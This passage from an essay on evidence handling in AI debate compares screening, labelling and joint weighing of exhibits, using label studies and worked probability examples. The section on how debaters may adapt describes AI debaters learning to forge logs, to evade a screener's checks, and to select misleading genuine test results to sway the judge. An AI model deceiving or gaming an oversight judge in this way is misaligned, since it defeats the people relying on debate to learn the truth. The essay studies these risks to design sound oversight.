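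People may also confuse a label about origin with a label about truth. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people social media posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Labelling the AI-generated images made people better at rejecting the false claims posted with them, but also made people doubt the true ones. It also made people more likely to believe false claims posted with human-made images. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw none, and they kept relying on labels even when some were wrong.

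In a debate, a judge might similarly take "verified log" to mean "verified safe". A more specific label could help, such as "this file matches the copy on the test server; nobody has checked the test". Designers would have to test the wording on the judge they plan to use, since Khan and colleagues' model judge at first ignored the labels on quotations.

A label can also hurt an honest debater whose opponent has better-documented evidence. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical profiles of Airbnb hosts, labelled as written by a person or by AI. The AI label reduced trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. By analogy, marking a sensor reading "unverified" may reduce the judge's trust in it more when the other debater's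 exhibits are all marked "verified", even if nobody could have verified the reading.

### What a threshold discards

Separate screening turns a degree of doubt into a yes or a no, which loses information in two ways. First, it can miss the support that one exhibit gives another. Suppose a screener rejects anything less than 50% likely to be genuine, and it judges a log to be 40% likely. The opponent's own records show that an engineer was using the test machine at the time stated in the log. If such a record is nine times as likely when the log is genuine as when it is fake, it raises the probability that the log is genuine to 86%. A screener that examined the log alone would have removed it before anyone could compare it with the records.

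The other loss comes from the screener's mistakes. Suppose that, besides missing one fake in five, the screener wrongly rejects one genuine log in ten. The chance that the component is safe is then 29% after a rejection, because the rejected log may have been genuine, and 17% if the debater never offered a log. A judge who sees neither the log nor the rejection cannot tell which happened and has to estimate 23% in both cases.

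Joint weighing avoids both losses. The judge can consider the log and the machine record together, and can treat the log as 40% likely to be genuine without rounding that down to zero. In theory this is the best procedure, since a judge who reasons perfectly never does worse with more information. But it is also the hardest for the judge, who has to know how often debaters forge logs, remember doubts about one exhibit while reading another, and resist a vivid fake. Human and model judges often fail to resist vivid fakes, and removing information can then improve the verdict. Most of the rules that O'Keefe wanted to borrow are based on that assumption.

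### How debaters may adapt

AI debaters may face the same screener in millions of training debates, whereas jurors change from trial to trial and few litigants face the same trial judge hundreds of times. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a scheme that rewards debaters according to the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in one answer, its defender receives a small reward and the other debater a small penalty. To keep debaters from making things up, the scheme relies on evidence that a person can check, such as links to scientific papers or code that runs. But a debater rewarded this way could learn what gets through a weak check without seeing the screener's instructions.

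More forgery and better forgery would each weaken the screen. If every debater without a genuine log forged one and the screener still caught 80% of the forgeries, a passed log should raise the judge's confidence to 78%. If the debaters also learned to evade half of the checks, that figure would fall to 63%, the same as with the original forgery rate and no screener. A judge who still relied on the screener's old record would remain 85% confident, and one who treated every passed log as genuine would remain 94% confident. Developers would therefore have to keep testing the screener on known fakes from the current debaters.

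A screener that catches every fake might instead push debaters toward misleading genuine evidence. Suppose a judge initially thinks a component is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An unsafe component passes the test 5% of the time and a safe one 80% of the time, and a debater can run the test ten times and show one pass. If the runs are independent, an unsafe component has a 40% chance of passing at least once, and a safe one is almost certain to. A judge who sees a genuine log of a pass should therefore be only 71% confident that the component is safe. A judge who assumes the debater ran the test once will be 94% confident, even though the screener has made no mistake.

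Asking the screener to judge more than genuineness creates another problem. Peruzzi and Cevolani (2024) use two cases involving economists to illustrate a "gatekeeper's dilemma" for trial judges who screen expert testimony. A trial judge who asks only whether the expert's methods are reliable is likely to admit testimony that misapplies good methods to the case, but there may be no agreed rules for deciding whether the methods apply. The same problem could arise with a genuine log of a sound test that used lighter loads than the component will carry in service. A screener can confirm what loads the test used, but the debaters may still have to argue over whether the result holds under the heavier loads.

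### Which procedure suits which debate

None of the debate experiments compared these five procedures, so any recommendation is an inference from the calculations and from studies of jurors, labels and model judges.

Software should check every exhibit before the judge reads anything when the check is fast and almost never wrong, as with a digital signature or an exact quotation from an agreed text. When checking genuineness takes a lot of work and many exhibits are irrelevant, it makes sense to rule on relevance first. A model judge can make that ruling itself if it can restart from an edited transcript, but someone else should make it for a human judge.

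Separate screening suits a judge who cannot start again, particularly when the exhibits are vivid. The screener also needs something the judge lacks, such as access to the test server. If the screener can only reread the log, it may reject genuine exhibits about as often as fakes, and in that case the judge would do better to see all the exhibits.

Labelling is preferable when the screener often makes mistakes that an opponent could expose. The debater whose log failed the check could then point to the machine record that supports the log. Before relying on labels, designers should swap them in finished debates, as Khan and colleagues did, to see whether the judge uses them and how badly a false label misleads it.

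Joint weighing works best for exhibits from independent sources that corroborate one another, if the developers can estimate the forgery rate and the judge uses it correctly. It is the only one of the five that gives partial weight to an exhibit that is partly credible but can't be checked, such as the unrecorded sensor reading.

A debate can also combine these procedures. A screener could rule on relevance while supposing that each exhibit is genuine, then check whether the relevant ones really are genuine, and remove only those it can show to be fake. The judge would weigh the remaining exhibits together with a statement of what the screener checked and how often that check fails. The judge would never have to trust an exhibit provisionally, because the screener would already have done so.
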